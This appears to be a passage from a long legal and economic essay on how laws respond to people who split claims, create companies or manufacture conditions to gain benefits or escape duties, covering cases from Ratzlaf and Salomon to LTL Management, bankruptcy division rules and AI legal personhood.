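| Canada, undisclosed | 25% | 12.5 | 80% |
| United States, undisclosed | 40% | 20 | 71% |
| Australia, usual rate for schemes | 50% | 25 | 67% |
| Britain | 60% | 30 | 63% |

Even at the British penalty rate of 60%, a scheme is worth trying for someone who cares only about the average result and thinks the chance of defeat is below 63%. How well penalties deter such schemes therefore depends heavily on detection, which is one reason to reduce them for taxpayers who disclose what they have done. British taxpayers can also avoid the penalty by giving up the advantage before HMRC refers the case to its advisory panel, and Australia halves its rate if the taxpayer's position was reasonably arguable. The American penalty has no comparable exception for honest, well-advised mistakes.

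### Uncertainty and official discretion

Business groups objected that the Liberty Global decision would leave companies unsure which ordinary transactions were safe. Mondaq's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* summarises the briefs they filed in support of a rehearing. The American Forest & Paper Association counted four competing standards of relevance, one each from the district judge, the appeal majority, the dissenting judge and the Tax Court. The Chamber of Commerce and a fuel industry group added that a strict penalty makes the uncertainty more expensive. This is their best point, because fining a company for guessing wrong on an unsettled question is harder to justify than making it pay the tax. An exception to the penalty for reasonable positions would answer much of the complaint, and the company would still owe the tax.

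The argument for accepting some uncertainty is that legislators cannot foresee every transaction. The Tenth Circuit majority quoted a congressional report's reasoning that a system consisting only of rules could not prevent all unintended results. In Project Soy, for example, the planners knew that the Treasury might close the gap and went ahead anyway. A more precise law would also show planners more clearly what they had to work around, although this does not settle whether tests of purpose lead to fewer mistakes than fixed lines.

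Hand ruled against Gregory, though people who stress the right to arrange one's affairs can quote him. None of the rules requires taxpayers to choose the most heavily taxed way of doing business. Someone who puts savings into a tax-free retirement account because it is tax-free uses the relief as the legislature intended. The objection is stronger when officials can decide what the legislature intended with little to restrain them. Hodes and Silva (2026) report in *Codified Economic Substance* that American tax examiners needed an executive's approval to raise the economic substance doctrine until the tax agency removed that requirement in 2022.

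Britain restrains its tax officials through the advisory panel, whose members come from outside HMRC. Before HMRC uses the general rule, it must normally get an opinion from three of them on whether the taxpayer's course of action was reasonable. The opinion does not bind HMRC, but a court must take it into account. Taxpayers therefore get an independent view before any trial, and others can learn from the panel's published opinions where the limits are. However, the panel considers an arrangement only after the taxpayer has carried it out, so it cannot advise someone who is still deciding what to do.

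A clearance, which is an official's advance confirmation that a transaction will have the expected tax result, would help businesses more, but it is of little use if officials refuse to answer the hard questions or take years to do so. HMRC gives clearances for some company reorganisations, but not under the general rule. The American tax agency announced in 2010 that it would not rule in advance on whether the economic substance doctrine was relevant to a transaction. In India, Tiger Global asked for an advance ruling only after the sale, and it waited until more than seven years after the sale for a final answer.

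Without a clearance, companies try to create evidence of a business purpose. Mondaq's *Threshold Relevancy Determination Rejected* advises them to record the business reasons for a transaction consistently in board papers, slides and press releases, and to avoid project names that suggest a tax objective. Such records can support a false purpose as well as a genuine one, as can the notes that British advisers tell families to keep about their gifts. Courts therefore have good reason to give more weight to a deal's effect on the company's finances than to what its managers wrote about it.

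Safe harbours avoid the question of purpose by exempting certain transactions or amounts. India, for example, does not apply its general anti-avoidance rule if the tax benefit in a year is 30 million rupees or less. Taxpayers below that limit know the rule will not apply to them, and officials do not spend time on small cases. But a limit on amounts gives people a reason to divide one large saving among several arrangements, just as a business owner might split a firm to stay below a tax threshold.

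## Splitting one claim into many

An allowance for each person, account or company is worth more to someone who can claim it through several. Suppose a grant scheme pays each firm up to 50,000, and an owner has a project that costs 200,000. The owner would collect 50,000 through one firm, but 200,000 by dividing the project equally among four. Thresholds for taxes and other duties create the same incentive to split.

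Legislators can respond to splitting in three main ways. They can punish it, add the parts together and apply the limit once, or disregard parts that someone created artificially to get the benefit.

### Cash payments below $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, which helps investigators find laundered money and undeclared income. In 1986 Congress banned "structuring", which means breaking up a transaction to prevent such a report.

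Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino in October 1988. When he came back a week later with a bag of cash, staff told him that they would have to report a cash payment above the limit but could accept a cashier's cheque. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. He used the cash, which nobody claimed came from a crime, to buy a $9,500 cheque from each of several banks, and paid off $76,000 of the debt with the cheques.

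Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the payments to avoid the reports, and a jury convicted him. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction 5–4 in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) because the jury had not considered whether he knew that structuring was illegal. The penalty applied only to people who broke the law "willfully". Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that this word had to add a further requirement, since the ban already required a purpose of evading the report.

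Ginsburg did not think splitting was obviously wrong. A shopkeeper might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she fears a tax audit, and other people might worry that a report would attract burglars. Ginsburg also pointed out that the law often permits splitting. In 1873 the Court had said that a man who owed $20 could write two cheques for $10 to escape a two-cent duty on cheques of $20 or more. Many Americans gave a relative $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day, to use two years' gift tax allowances.

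Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, replied that a person convicted of structuring must already have known about the reporting rule and tried to defeat it, and so could hardly complain of a lack of warning. Ten of the eleven federal appeals courts that had considered the question had taken the same view. The exception was a 1993 decision in Boston. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived manual for prosecutors, describes that decision as the first to depart from a uniform line of cases.

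Later in 1994 Congress sided with Blackmun by giving structuring its own penalty without the word "willfully", so prosecutors no longer have to prove that the defendant knew structuring was a crime. Ginsburg's shopkeeper now commits an offence even if she earned all her money lawfully and pays her taxes. In 2019, after complaints that the tax agency had seized the lawful earnings of small businesses like hers, Congress largely restricted the agency's seizures for structuring to money from an illegal source.

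A criminal penalty is a severe response to splitting, but the alternatives work badly. Officials cannot refuse a payment to someone who avoids a report, because that person has not applied for one. Banks must add together a customer's same-day cash transactions if they know about them, but a bank that sells one cheque for $9,500 cannot see the cheques that other banks sell.

### Dividing a business to avoid VAT

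Adding the parts together works better when officials can find them all. A British business must register for value added tax (VAT), a sales tax usually charged at 20%, if its taxable sales over 12 months exceed a threshold, which rose to £90,000 in April 2024. If a couple's café takes £150,000 a year, but one of them runs the tables and the other runs the takeaway counter as a separate business, each taking £75,000, neither has to register. A single registered café charging the same prices would owe £25,000 in VAT, less the VAT on its own purchases.

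Schedule 1 to the Value Added Tax Act 1994 lets HMRC direct that the two businesses count as one taxable person if their separation is artificial. HMRC must consider how closely they are linked financially, economically and organisationally. Its case would be good if the couple shared a till, staff and suppliers, but weaker if each rented separate premises and kept their own profits.

Until 1997 HMRC also had to show that avoiding registration was a main reason for the separation. Parliament removed that condition, so the couple cannot defeat a direction just by giving an honest reason for dividing the work. Officials no longer have to argue about motive, but the rule now catches some families who never thought about VAT. A direction takes effect no earlier than the day HMRC makes it, which makes the rule less harsh but also means it does little to deter tax planners. The couple keep what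 they saved before the direction unless HMRC can show that there was really only one business all along.

### Farm payments and the people behind the companies

American farmers have been splitting their operations for decades to collect more subsidies. A 1985 law limited the main crop payments to $50,000 per person a year. In 1987 GAO reported that farmers were reorganising their businesses so that more people and companies would qualify, and it called for basic changes to the limit.

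Congress responded by requiring recipients to be "actively engaged in farming" and by restricting the number of businesses through which one person could receive payments. A farmer could still collect twice the limit by receiving one full payment directly and owning half of each of two companies that also received full payments.

In 2008 Congress replaced that restriction with attribution. Officials trace payments through up to four levels of ownership and count them against the individual owners' personal limits. Someone who owns ten companies therefore has the same limit as someone who owns none.

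Officials stop tracing when they reach a human being, so a farm can still multiply its payments by adding people. Each member of a general partnership has a separate payment limit if they contribute labour or management to the farm. GAO warned in 2004 and 2013 that the rules defined management so loosely that officials struggled to tell whether a member's contribution was significant. A member who lived far away could claim to contribute by making decisions over the telephone.

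In 2015 the Department of Agriculture tightened the test for partnerships that include non-relatives. Usually only one member can now qualify through management alone, though large and complex farms can have up to three. These members must keep records of their work. Partnerships made up only of relatives are exempt, and in 2018 Congress extended the definition of family to first cousins, nieces and nephews.

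A July 2025 law raised the limit for the main crop programmes from $125,000 to $155,000 and tied future increases to inflation. It also treated limited liability companies and similar businesses like general partnerships. Five farmers who owned such a company previously shared one $125,000 limit, but they can now receive up to $775,000 between them.

There is a reasonable case for this second change. The same five farmers could already have had five limits by forming a partnership, and a subsidy should not depend on whether they also wanted a company's protection from debts. But that protection makes it safer for relatives to join in name only, since members of a general partnership are personally liable for its debts. Officials therefore have more reason to check who actually farms, which is the part of the test that GAO found weakest.

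### Conditions created artificially

European Union farm law has a more general rule. A 2003 regulation, quoted in the Court of Justice's *Planes Bresco* (2016), denied payments to anyone who "artificially created the conditions required for obtaining such payments" to gain an advantage contrary to the scheme's objectives. Later regulations use similar words.

Slancheva sila, a Bulgarian company, applied for rural development money to build a small solar power station. The Bulgarian paying agency refused to pay because it suspected that the company and other applicants had divided a larger project among themselves. In September 2013 the Court of Justice held that an agency must establish both an objective and a subjective element to refuse aid on this ground. The objective element is that the payment would not serve the scheme's purpose, even though the applicant meets the scheme's formal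 conditions. The subjective element is that the applicant created those conditions exclusively to obtain an advantage contrary to that purpose.

An agency can rely on legal, economic and personal links between the applicants, and on signs that they deliberately coordinated their projects. But the Official Journal of the European Union's *Wyrok Trybunału (szósta izba) z dnia 12 września 2013 r* (2013), a Polish-language notice of the judgment, records that an agency may not reject an application solely because the project lacks functional independence or the applicants are legally connected. It must also consider the other objective features of the case.

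Two sisters who each inherit half a field might both install solar panels and share a cable to the grid. Their projects depend on each other, but the sisters are separate investors, and a scheme to encourage small businesses may well be intended to help both. An investor who sets up two companies shortly before the deadline, gives each company half of one field and submits matching applications has a much weaker claim. An agency that looked only at the shared cable could not tell these cases apart.

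*The “Abuse of Rights” in Light of the CJEU Case Law* (2014) discusses the decision as an example of abuse of rights, a principle that stops people from using EU rules for purposes the rules do not serve. The Court had set out a similar two-part test in 2000, in a case about a German company that exported potato starch to Switzerland, collected export refunds, and had the starch brought straight back.

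The word "exclusively" makes the *Slancheva sila* test harder for officials to meet than the British VAT rule, which no longer requires a bad purpose. A planner who can show a genuine commercial reason for using two companies may escape the test, but honest applicants with connections are also less likely to lose their grants. The Court interpreted the phrase "artificially created conditions" again in *SC Avio Lucos SRL v Agenţia de Plăţi şi Intervenţie pentru Agricultură* (2022), a Romanian case about payments that depended on farmers keeping their own animals.

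### Dividing a fixed sum among claims

All these rules require someone to find the parts and judge how they are related. Another approach is to choose a payment method that gives people no reason to split their claims. Economists have studied this for bankruptcies, where the fund is too small to pay every claim in full.

Under the proportional rule, each claimant receives

award = fund × own claim ÷ total of all claims.

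The equal awards rule gives every claimant the same amount, but never more than they claimed. The equal losses rule reduces every claim by the same amount, but never below zero.

Suppose Anna and Ben each claim 100 from a fund of 100. All three rules give them 50 each. Ben then transfers half his claim to a company he owns, leaving claims of 100, 50 and 50. Equal awards gives each claim 33.3, so Ben and his company receive 66.7 together. The proportional rule gives Anna 50 and each of the other claims 25, so Ben gains nothing. Under equal losses, each claim is reduced by 33.3, so Ben and his company receive only 33.3 together.

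Equal losses has the opposite weakness of rewarding people who merge their claims. If two different people had held the claims of 50, they could have raised their joint award from 33.3 to 50 by combining them. *Claims Problems* (2014), a survey of this research, calls a rule merging-proof if no group can gain by combining claims, and splitting-proof if nobody can gain by dividing one. Equal awards is merging-proof but not splitting-proof.

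Barry O'Neill proved in *A problem of rights arbitration from the Talmud* (1982) that, under certain conditions, the proportional rule is the only one under which claimants gain nothing by merging or splitting their claims. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) lists these conditions. The rule must pay out the whole fund and treat claimants symmetrically. Small changes in the claims must cause only small changes in the awards, and adding someone with a claim of zero must make no difference.

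An example shows why these conditions lead to proportional shares. If the fund is 100 and the claims are 60 and 140, the first claim can be split into three claims of 20 and the second into seven. Symmetry requires all ten small claims to receive the same amount, so each receives 10. Since splitting must not change what either side receives in total, the two sides must receive 30 and 70, in proportion to their original claims. With more than two claimants, one can first merge the claims of everyone except the person whose award is in question, then split both sides in the same way. The condition about small changes extends the result to claims that do not divide into equal units.

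Other researchers have reached the proportional rule from different assumptions. Schlegel (2026), in *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, considers rules that give consistent results for any pair of claimants and the same awards whether officials divide the fund all at once or revise the division as its size changes. Among these, only the proportional rule is both merging-proof and splitting-proof. The paper is a preprint whose proof ideas came from AI models, although Schlegel reports verifying the results.

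Even with this theorem, an equal payment to every citizen is safe from splitting as long as nobody can add a name to the list. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2003), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, ask which rules stop a group from gaining by moving claims among its members, when there are at least three claimants and nobody can join or leave. Both the proportional rule and equal division do. Equal division works because moving claims does not change the number of people.

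### Splitting a claim and creating one

Proportional division protects Anna only if Ben's claims still add up to 100. Suppose instead of dividing his claim, Ben brings in a new claim of 100 held by his company. There are now three claims of 100 on the fund, and the proportional rule gives each 33.3. Ben and his company together receive 66.7, the same amount Ben would have received by splitting his claim under equal awards.

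| Claims on a fund of 100 | Ben's side under equal awards | Proportional | Equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna 100, Ben 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Anna 100, Ben 50 + 50 | 66.7 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Anna 100, Ben 100 + 100 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

No rule in the table prevents the gain in the last row, and there may be no reason to prevent it. If the new claim belonged to an independent person with their own need, giving that person a share would serve the fund's purpose. The objection is that the new claimant passes the money back to Ben. A formula based only on the sizes of the claims cannot distinguish these cases. The same problem arises with votes, where a new voter might be a copied digital mind with interests of its own.

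Creating a claim also differs from inventing a false one. Zumer and colleagues study people who exaggerate what a fund owes them. The proportional rule alone does not discourage this. If Anna claims 100 and Ben's true claim is close to zero, the first units he falsely claims each add almost a full unit to his award. Zumer and colleagues find that the proportional rule guarantees honest claims only if proving a true claim costs nothing and making a false one costs at least the amount claimed.

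They recommend another rule, from a family based on a division in the Talmud, which works when the costs of proof are less extreme. With two claimants, the rule makes honesty the best strategy if proving a true claim costs no more than half its amount and making a false one costs at least half. But it can reward splitting when the fund is small compared with the claims, so a rule that deters lies may protect less well against splitting. Requiring evidence would not stop Ben in the last row of the table either, because he could prove that the new claim was real.

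What limits him is the cost of creating claims. If Ben's side holds k claims of 100 against Anna's one, its proportional share is

100 × k ÷ (k + 1).

The second claim adds 16.7 to his side's total, the third 8.3 and the tenth less than 1. If each new claim cost 10 to create, Ben would stop at two claims. A scheme that pays a fixed amount to every claimant from an open-ended budget doesn't limit splitting in this way, because the tenth claimant brings in as much as the second.

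Computer networks face both problems. In a Sybil attack, which John Douceur described in 2002, one operator runs many false identities to gain influence over a network that treats each identity as a separate participant. Bitcoin reduces this danger because a participant's chance of adding the next batch of transactions and earning the reward is proportional to their computing power. An operator gains nothing by splitting one computer's power among a thousand accounts, but can still gain by buying a second computer if the extra rewards exceed the cost of the machine and its electricity.

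## Companies created to carry a claim or shed a duty

Registering a new company costs very little. The law treats the company as a person separate from its owner, so it can hold a claim the owner could not make or take on a debt the owner would rather not pay, while the owner still decides everything it does.

The leading case is *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897). In 1892 Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business to a new company in which he held 20,001 shares and his wife and five of his children held one each. The company paid him partly in secured debt, which ranked ahead of ordinary creditors' claims when it failed soon afterwards. The liquidator argued that the company was only Salomon under another name. The House of Lords held that it was a separate legal person and that Salomon did not have to pay its debts.

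In *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013), Lord Sumption of the UK Supreme Court called the separateness of a company from its shareholders "the whole foundation of English company and insolvency law". People lend to a company because its property belongs to it and not to its shareholders. If judges often ignored this separation, an owner's personal creditors could take assets that the company's creditors were relying on. Owners must also accept the disadvantages of separation. In 1925 the House of Lords held that a man who owned all the shares in a timber company had no insurable interest in its timber, so he could not claim on his insurance when it burned.

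Courts sometimes disregard a company by finding that the documents are a sham, by "piercing the veil" between the company and its controller, or by reading a statute in a way that makes the company irrelevant. These approaches have different conditions and apply to different cases, though lawyers often conflate them.

### Shams

A document is a sham if the people who signed it meant to create different rights from the ones it describes, or none at all. The usual English definition comes from Lord Justice Diplock in *Snook v London and West Riding Investments* (1967). Snook had raised money on his car using papers that presented the deal as a sale followed by hire purchase. When he fell behind, the car was seized, and he argued that the papers were a sham. Diplock said that all the parties must have intended to mislead, and Snook lost because the finance company had not.

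Under the sham doctrine, a court goes by what the parties privately agreed if their documents say something different. If a landlord leases a warehouse to a company but both privately agree that the company will have no right to enter it, the lease is a sham. If they do want the company to have that right, the lease is genuine, even if the company has no use for a warehouse and the landlord's only aim is to save tax. The doctrine would therefore not have helped the tax authority against Evelyn Gregory, whose company really did receive the shares and pass them on.

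### Piercing the veil

Michael Prest's companies owned seven residential properties in Britain when he and his wife Yasmin divorced. A judge awarded her £17.5 million, and Prest paid almost none of it. The judge found that he used the companies as a "money box", and ordered him to have them transfer the properties to her. But the divorce statute let a court transfer only property to which a spouse was "entitled", and the companies argued that the properties were theirs.

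Lord Sumption thought that earlier judges had confused two principles when they called companies a "facade" or a "sham". Under the concealment principle, a court may look behind a company to find out who is really acting. This does not pierce the veil, because the court is only establishing the facts and leaves the company's separate personality intact. Under the evasion principle, a court may pierce the veil by disregarding that separate personality if the controller already has a legal obligation and interposes a company to defeat it.

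Both principles applied to Horne, a former managing director of Gilford Motor Co. who had promised not to compete with it. He set up a company named after his wife and competed through that. In 1933 the Court of Appeal granted injunctions against both Horne and the company. Sumption explained the injunction against Horne by concealment, since he was really running the business, and the one against the company by evasion, since it had made no promise itself. He added that this did not make Horne and the company the same person for every purpose. Horne's personal creditors, for example, could not have taken the company's assets.

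In *Jones v Lipman* (1962), a man agreed to sell a property for £5,250, changed his mind, and transferred it for £3,000 to a company he had bought for the purpose. The judge ordered the company to hand it over to the buyers. Disregarding a company can hurt someone who had no part in the scheme. Here, a bank had lent the company about half of the £3,000, and the order took away what was apparently the company's only asset. Sumption thought, however, that the bank could have protected itself by taking security.

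Yasmin Prest got the properties because the court inferred that the companies held them on trust for her husband. It drew that inference partly from his refusal to explain where the purchase money came from. The court did not pierce the veil, because he had put the properties into the companies long before the marriage broke down and so was not evading an obligation to her. Some of the other judges were wary of Lord Sumption's two principles, and Lord Clarke pointed out that nobody had discussed the distinction between them in argument.

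American courts use a looser test, which varies between states and does not require the owner to have owed an earlier obligation. They generally ask whether the company was so closely intertwined with its owner that it was the owner's "alter ego", and whether treating the two as separate would lead to fraud or injustice. Judges look at whether the owner mixed personal and company money, ignored formalities such as keeping accounts, or gave the company too little capital for its business.

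The American test also has limits. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi had run over a pedestrian in New York. It belonged to one of ten companies in which Carlton was a shareholder, each of which owned only two taxis and carried the minimum insurance of $10,000. The injured man claimed that the companies operated as one business and that their owners had divided it to avoid paying for accidents. New York's highest court held that this was not enough to make Carlton personally liable. The complaint had to allege that he was really carrying on the business for himself, for instance by moving money in and out of the companies as he pleased. The majority thought the legislature should raise the insurance minimum if it was too low.

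Judge Keating, who dissented, thought the legislature had set the insurance minimum for owners who could not afford more, not to protect people who deliberately kept their companies poor. His view fits the facts better, because a pedestrian, unlike a lender, cannot choose to deal with a richer company. But the majority's view is easier to apply, since many small firms would struggle to say how much capital is enough.

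### Reading the statute by its purpose

Owners of empty commercial buildings in England usually have to pay business rates, a local property tax. Some tried to avoid them by granting short leases to new companies with no assets or business. By statute, the "owner" who must pay is the person "entitled to possession", which seemed to mean the new company once it held the lease. In one version, the company was then dissolved without paying. In the other, it went into voluntary liquidation, which exempted it from rates, and the liquidation was prolonged to extend the exemption.

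In *Hurstwood Properties (A) Ltd and others v Rossendale Borough Council and another* (2021), the UK Supreme Court unanimously allowed two councils to pursue landlords for rates on empty buildings they had leased to new companies. Another 55 similar cases were waiting. Both sides accepted that the leases were not shams, and under ordinary property law the new companies were entitled to possession. But Parliament taxed empty buildings to encourage whoever could bring them back into use to do so. The judges held that it could not have meant to tax a company that had received a lease only to avoid rates and had no practical ability to use the building or let anyone else use it, so the landlords were still the owners for this tax.

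The councils also asked the court to pierce the corporate veil. This argument failed because the evasion principle requires an existing obligation, and these schemes stopped the obligation from arising. Rates accrue daily, so a landlord that grants a lease on 1 February still owes rates for January, but never owes them for February if the new company counts as the owner from that date. The judges also doubted whether the evasion principle was coherent.

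Anyone who plans early enough can therefore escape the English veil-piercing rule, but may still lose on the meaning of the statute. The purposive approach is also less drastic, because the company remains a legal person with a valid lease and just isn't the "owner" for this one tax. According to CaseMine's *Commentary on Emeraldshaw Ltd v Sheffield Magistrates' Court*, the Court of Appeal has since held that the test applies generally, not only to schemes like those in *Hurstwood*. But the approach would do little for the pedestrian in New York unless a court could read the insurance law in his favour.

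### LTL Management

Whereas the landlords in *Hurstwood* wanted to get rid of a duty, Johnson & Johnson wanted to move one into a company that could then claim bankruptcy protection. Thousands of people with cancer were suing Johnson & Johnson, alleging that its talcum powder contained asbestos, which the company denies. It had settled about 6,800 claims for just under $1 billion in total and had more than 1,500 others dismissed without payment, but the number of lawsuits grew rapidly after one very large verdict.

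In 2021 Johnson & Johnson divided the subsidiary responsible for the talc claims. One of the resulting companies, LTL Management, took on the talc liabilities and an agreement that Johnson & Johnson would fund them up to roughly $61.5 billion. LTL promptly filed for bankruptcy, which would suspend the lawsuits and could permanently settle all the claims, including those of people who had not yet fallen ill. The rest of the group would get these benefits without going bankrupt.

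The bankruptcy judge allowed the case to continue because he thought claimants would be paid faster and more fairly than in the ordinary courts. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ordered him to dismiss it (*In re LTL Management LLC*, 2023). A company must file for bankruptcy in good faith, which the Third Circuit said requires financial distress, and LTL was "highly solvent" because of the funding agreement. Even a sincere belief by Johnson & Johnson that bankruptcy was best for everybody could not justify denying claimants the chance to put their case to a jury. The court did not decide whether splitting a company to shed an unwanted liability is always contrary to the purposes of bankruptcy law.

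Within hours of the dismissal, LTL accepted a new funding agreement, realistically worth around $30 billion, and filed for bankruptcy again. It had given up more than $30 billion of promised support, and its chief legal officer admitted that the reduction was meant to resolve the court's concern that LTL was not distressed enough for bankruptcy.

LTL's second bankruptcy filing failed as well, because the company was still not in enough financial distress. Its own expert put the talc liabilities at $21 billion in the worst case, while the parent that now backed it would fetch an estimated $22.3 billion even in a forced sale. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal in *In re LTL Management LLC* (2024) and left it to another court to decide whether LTL had acted in bad faith by giving up the money.

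A test of financial distress leaves an awkward gap because it works against a company whose creator has funded it properly, while a more ruthless creator could pass the test by leaving the company with less. Creditors would then have to rely on other rules, such as those that let them undo transfers made to put assets out of their reach. LTL's funds were easier to establish than anyone's motives, but LTL had partly chosen how much money it had.

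A Texas bankruptcy court dismissed a third attempt, by a subsidiary called Red River Talc, in March 2025 for different reasons. The judge rejected the claimants' argument that the group had acted in bad faith, Texas Lawbook reports, and said that resolving mass injury claims is a valid purpose of bankruptcy. The law firm Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson's Red River Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* explains that the plan would have released claims against companies that were not bankrupt, without every claimant's consent. The US Supreme Court had ruled out such releases in 2024, and the judge would not make an exception for a plan that supposedly paid everyone in full.

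Johnson & Johnson went back to fighting the lawsuits. In July 2026 it offered $5.5 billion to settle the remaining ovarian cancer claims if at least 95% of claimants took part, according to ABC News' *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement to end marathon legal fight* (2026). That is less than the roughly $9 billion it had proposed through Red River. Defeating the bankruptcy restored claimants' right to a trial but did not necessarily get them more money.

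### Claims moved to a better claimant

Sometimes the holder of an existing claim transfers it to someone who can sue in a particular court. In *Kramer v. Caribbean Mills* (1969), a Panamanian company said that a Haitian company owed it $165,000 for shares. US federal courts can hear many disputes between an American and a foreigner, but generally not a contract dispute between two foreign companies. The Panamanian company therefore assigned its claim to Kramer, a Texas lawyer, for $1. Kramer separately agreed to pay back 95% of any net recovery.

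Kramer won before a jury, but the US Supreme Court held that the federal courts had no power to hear the case. A statute denies them jurisdiction if someone has been made a party "improperly or collusively" to obtain it. Kramer had no earlier connection with the dispute, had paid almost nothing for the claim, and admitted that the assignment was meant to get the case into federal court. The Panamanian company would have received almost all the money. The Court feared that if such assignments worked, people could move ordinary contract and injury cases into federal courts whenever they liked. Its ruling removed only the access to federal court that the assignment was meant to create. The debt was not cancelled, and a state court could still hear the claim.

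Philip Morris wanted to challenge Australia's plain packaging requirement for tobacco before an international tribunal. When the Australian government announced the planned requirement in April 2010, a Swiss company owned the group's Australian business. Australia had an investment treaty with Hong Kong but not with Switzerland. In February 2011 the group transferred the business to Philip Morris Asia, an existing Hong Kong company. Later that year Philip Morris Asia began arbitration under the treaty, claiming that the packaging law had taken the value of its trademarks.

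In December 2015 the tribunal refused to hear the claim. It held that an investor abuses its rights if it changes its corporate structure to gain treaty protection when a specific dispute is already reasonably foreseeable. Philip Morris Asia said that the reorganisation had other purposes, including tax, but the tribunal found that the main purpose, if not the only one, was to bring this claim. It did not object to companies choosing a country for its treaties before any particular dispute is foreseeable. The test depends on both purpose and timing, so a group that had moved its Australian business to Hong Kong in 2005 would probably have had its claim heard. As in *Hurstwood*, companies that plan early do better, but here that is because treaties are meant to attract investors who plan ahead.

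### Legal personhood for AI

An AI system could take the place of any of these companies only if the law let it hold rights or owe duties. The nature of legal personhood doesn't rule this out, since legislators have given it to companies, Indian temples and a river in New Zealand. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, distinguishes instrumental reasons for granting it, which concern what is convenient for everyone else, such as having somebody to sue, from inherent reasons, which concern what the entity is owed because it matters morally. He thinks that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and none should at present.

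In the best-known proposal for robot personhood, the European Parliament asked the European Commission in 2017 to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", so that they would be responsible for the damage they cause. Critics replied that this would protect manufacturers. If a firm sells delivery robots that are each a legal person with 1,000 in its account, and one of them causes 50,000 of damage, the victim gets only 1,000 and the manufacturer keeps its profit. Carlton's companies limited what victims could recover in a similar way, since each had only two taxis and a small insurance policy.

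Courts might not be able to hold the manufacturer liable in the robot's place. If the robot was the responsible person from the start, the manufacturer has not evaded any existing obligation, so the English evasion principle would not apply, for the same reason as in *Hurstwood*. An American court could ask whether the robot was the manufacturer's alter ego, but the manufacturer may have stopped controlling the robot after selling it. A similar problem arose with an earlier novel legal person, the International Tin Council, which governments set up to stabilise the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985 with large unpaid debts, and in 1989 the House of Lords held that its creditors could not recover them from the member states.

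The usual reply is that personhood can be limited. A legislature can choose which rights and duties each kind of legal person has. Children, for example, can own property but not vote, and companies can make contracts but not marry. Some scholars and law reform bodies have suggested a special legal entity for driverless cars. Others use the Roman *peculium* as a model. This was a fund with which a slave could trade although he was not a legal person. People who dealt with him could generally claim against his master up to the value of the fund. A legislature could similarly require every electronic person to hold a minimum sum or carry insurance.

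That would answer the financial part of the objection, but requiring the manufacturer to buy the insurance would protect victims equally well without creating a new person. Chesterman prefers making AI systems traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight and requiring financial security for possible harm. American law already lets software make contracts for the people who use it. The instrumental case for AI personhood therefore looks weak. This does not affect the inherent case, because insurance for victims does not protect a system that might itself be a victim.

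Current law is against legal personhood for AI. The European Commission never proposed the electronic persons that the Parliament had asked about, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems have no legal personality. Several American states have also legislated against AI personhood. In 2022 Idaho ruled out personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah statute forbids government bodies to recognise AI, plants, land or the weather, among other things, as legal persons. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would have gone further by declaring AI systems "nonsentient".

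These statutes would stop the firm with a thousand minds from collecting stipends in their names, at least under state law. Because the statutes define who counts as a legal person, they would also prevent the minds from suing the firm for mistreatment, whether or not the minds feel anything, which a legislature can't settle by statute.

The company cases are a poor guide on this point because disregarding a company does not hurt it, and even the bank in *Jones v Lipman* lost only money. A sentient mind would still have its needs if a court disregarded it.

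A court would not have to disregard the mind's separate personhood completely. Horne's company remained a separate person for other purposes, and a law could likewise treat a mind's bank account as the firm's while protecting the mind from cruelty or deletion. If a court instead applied the *Hurstwood* test to the stipend itself, and held that only a mind with real control over the money was entitled to it, the firm would lose its income, as intended. But captive minds, who depend most on the payment, would fail the test and lose it too.

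## Self-created hardship in planning, contract and other law

People who want relief from a rule can sometimes create the hardship that the relief is for. American zoning laws, for example, divide a town into districts and limit what owners can build in each. A variance lets an owner depart from these limits when they are unusually hard on one property, but the owner may have caused that hardship by dividing the land badly.

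### Zoning variances

New York's Town Law, reproduced in Justia's *Zoning Board of Appeals* (2022), defines two kinds of variance. A use variance lets an owner use land for a prohibited purpose, such as a shop in a residential district. An area variance relaxes a rule about dimensions, such as the minimum width of a plot.

Under another section of the same law, the New York State Senate's *Permitted action by board of appeals*, an owner seeking a use variance must show that no permitted use would bring a reasonable return, that the problem is not common in the district, that the new use would not change the neighbourhood's essential character, and that the hardship "has not been self-created". For an area variance, the board weighs the benefit to the owner against the harm to the neighbourhood. It must consider whether the owner created the difficulty, but can still grant the variance if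 the owner did.

Suppose every plot must be at least 100 feet wide, and a developer divides a 280-foot strip into two plots of 100 feet and one of 80. He created the problem with the third plot and could have avoided it by making two 140-foot plots. The board might still let him build on it if many nearby houses stand on 80-foot plots and another would bother nobody.

Boards and courts used to refuse many applications for area variances, according to Farrell Fritz's *Self-Created Hardships*. New York's highest court then ruled that self-created hardship was only one factor, and the legislature adopted that approach in 1992. In *Sasso v. Osgood*, the same court held that owners no longer had to prove "practical difficulties" as well, and let a man build a boathouse on an undersized waterfront plot. The stricter rule for use variances is reasonable because they allow something the town has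 excluded from the whole district. If owners could create the grounds for one, they could in effect rewrite the zoning.

It is less clear whether people create their own hardship by buying land that they know is restricted. New York courts generally hold that buyers who seek a use variance do, and treat them as knowing the zoning rules even if they never checked. Suppose a plot is worth 100,000 as a site for a house and 400,000 as a site for a shop. If a buyer pays 100,000, the price reflects the restriction and a variance would bring a gain of 300,000, whereas a buyer who pays 400,000 risks losing 300,000 if the variance is refused.

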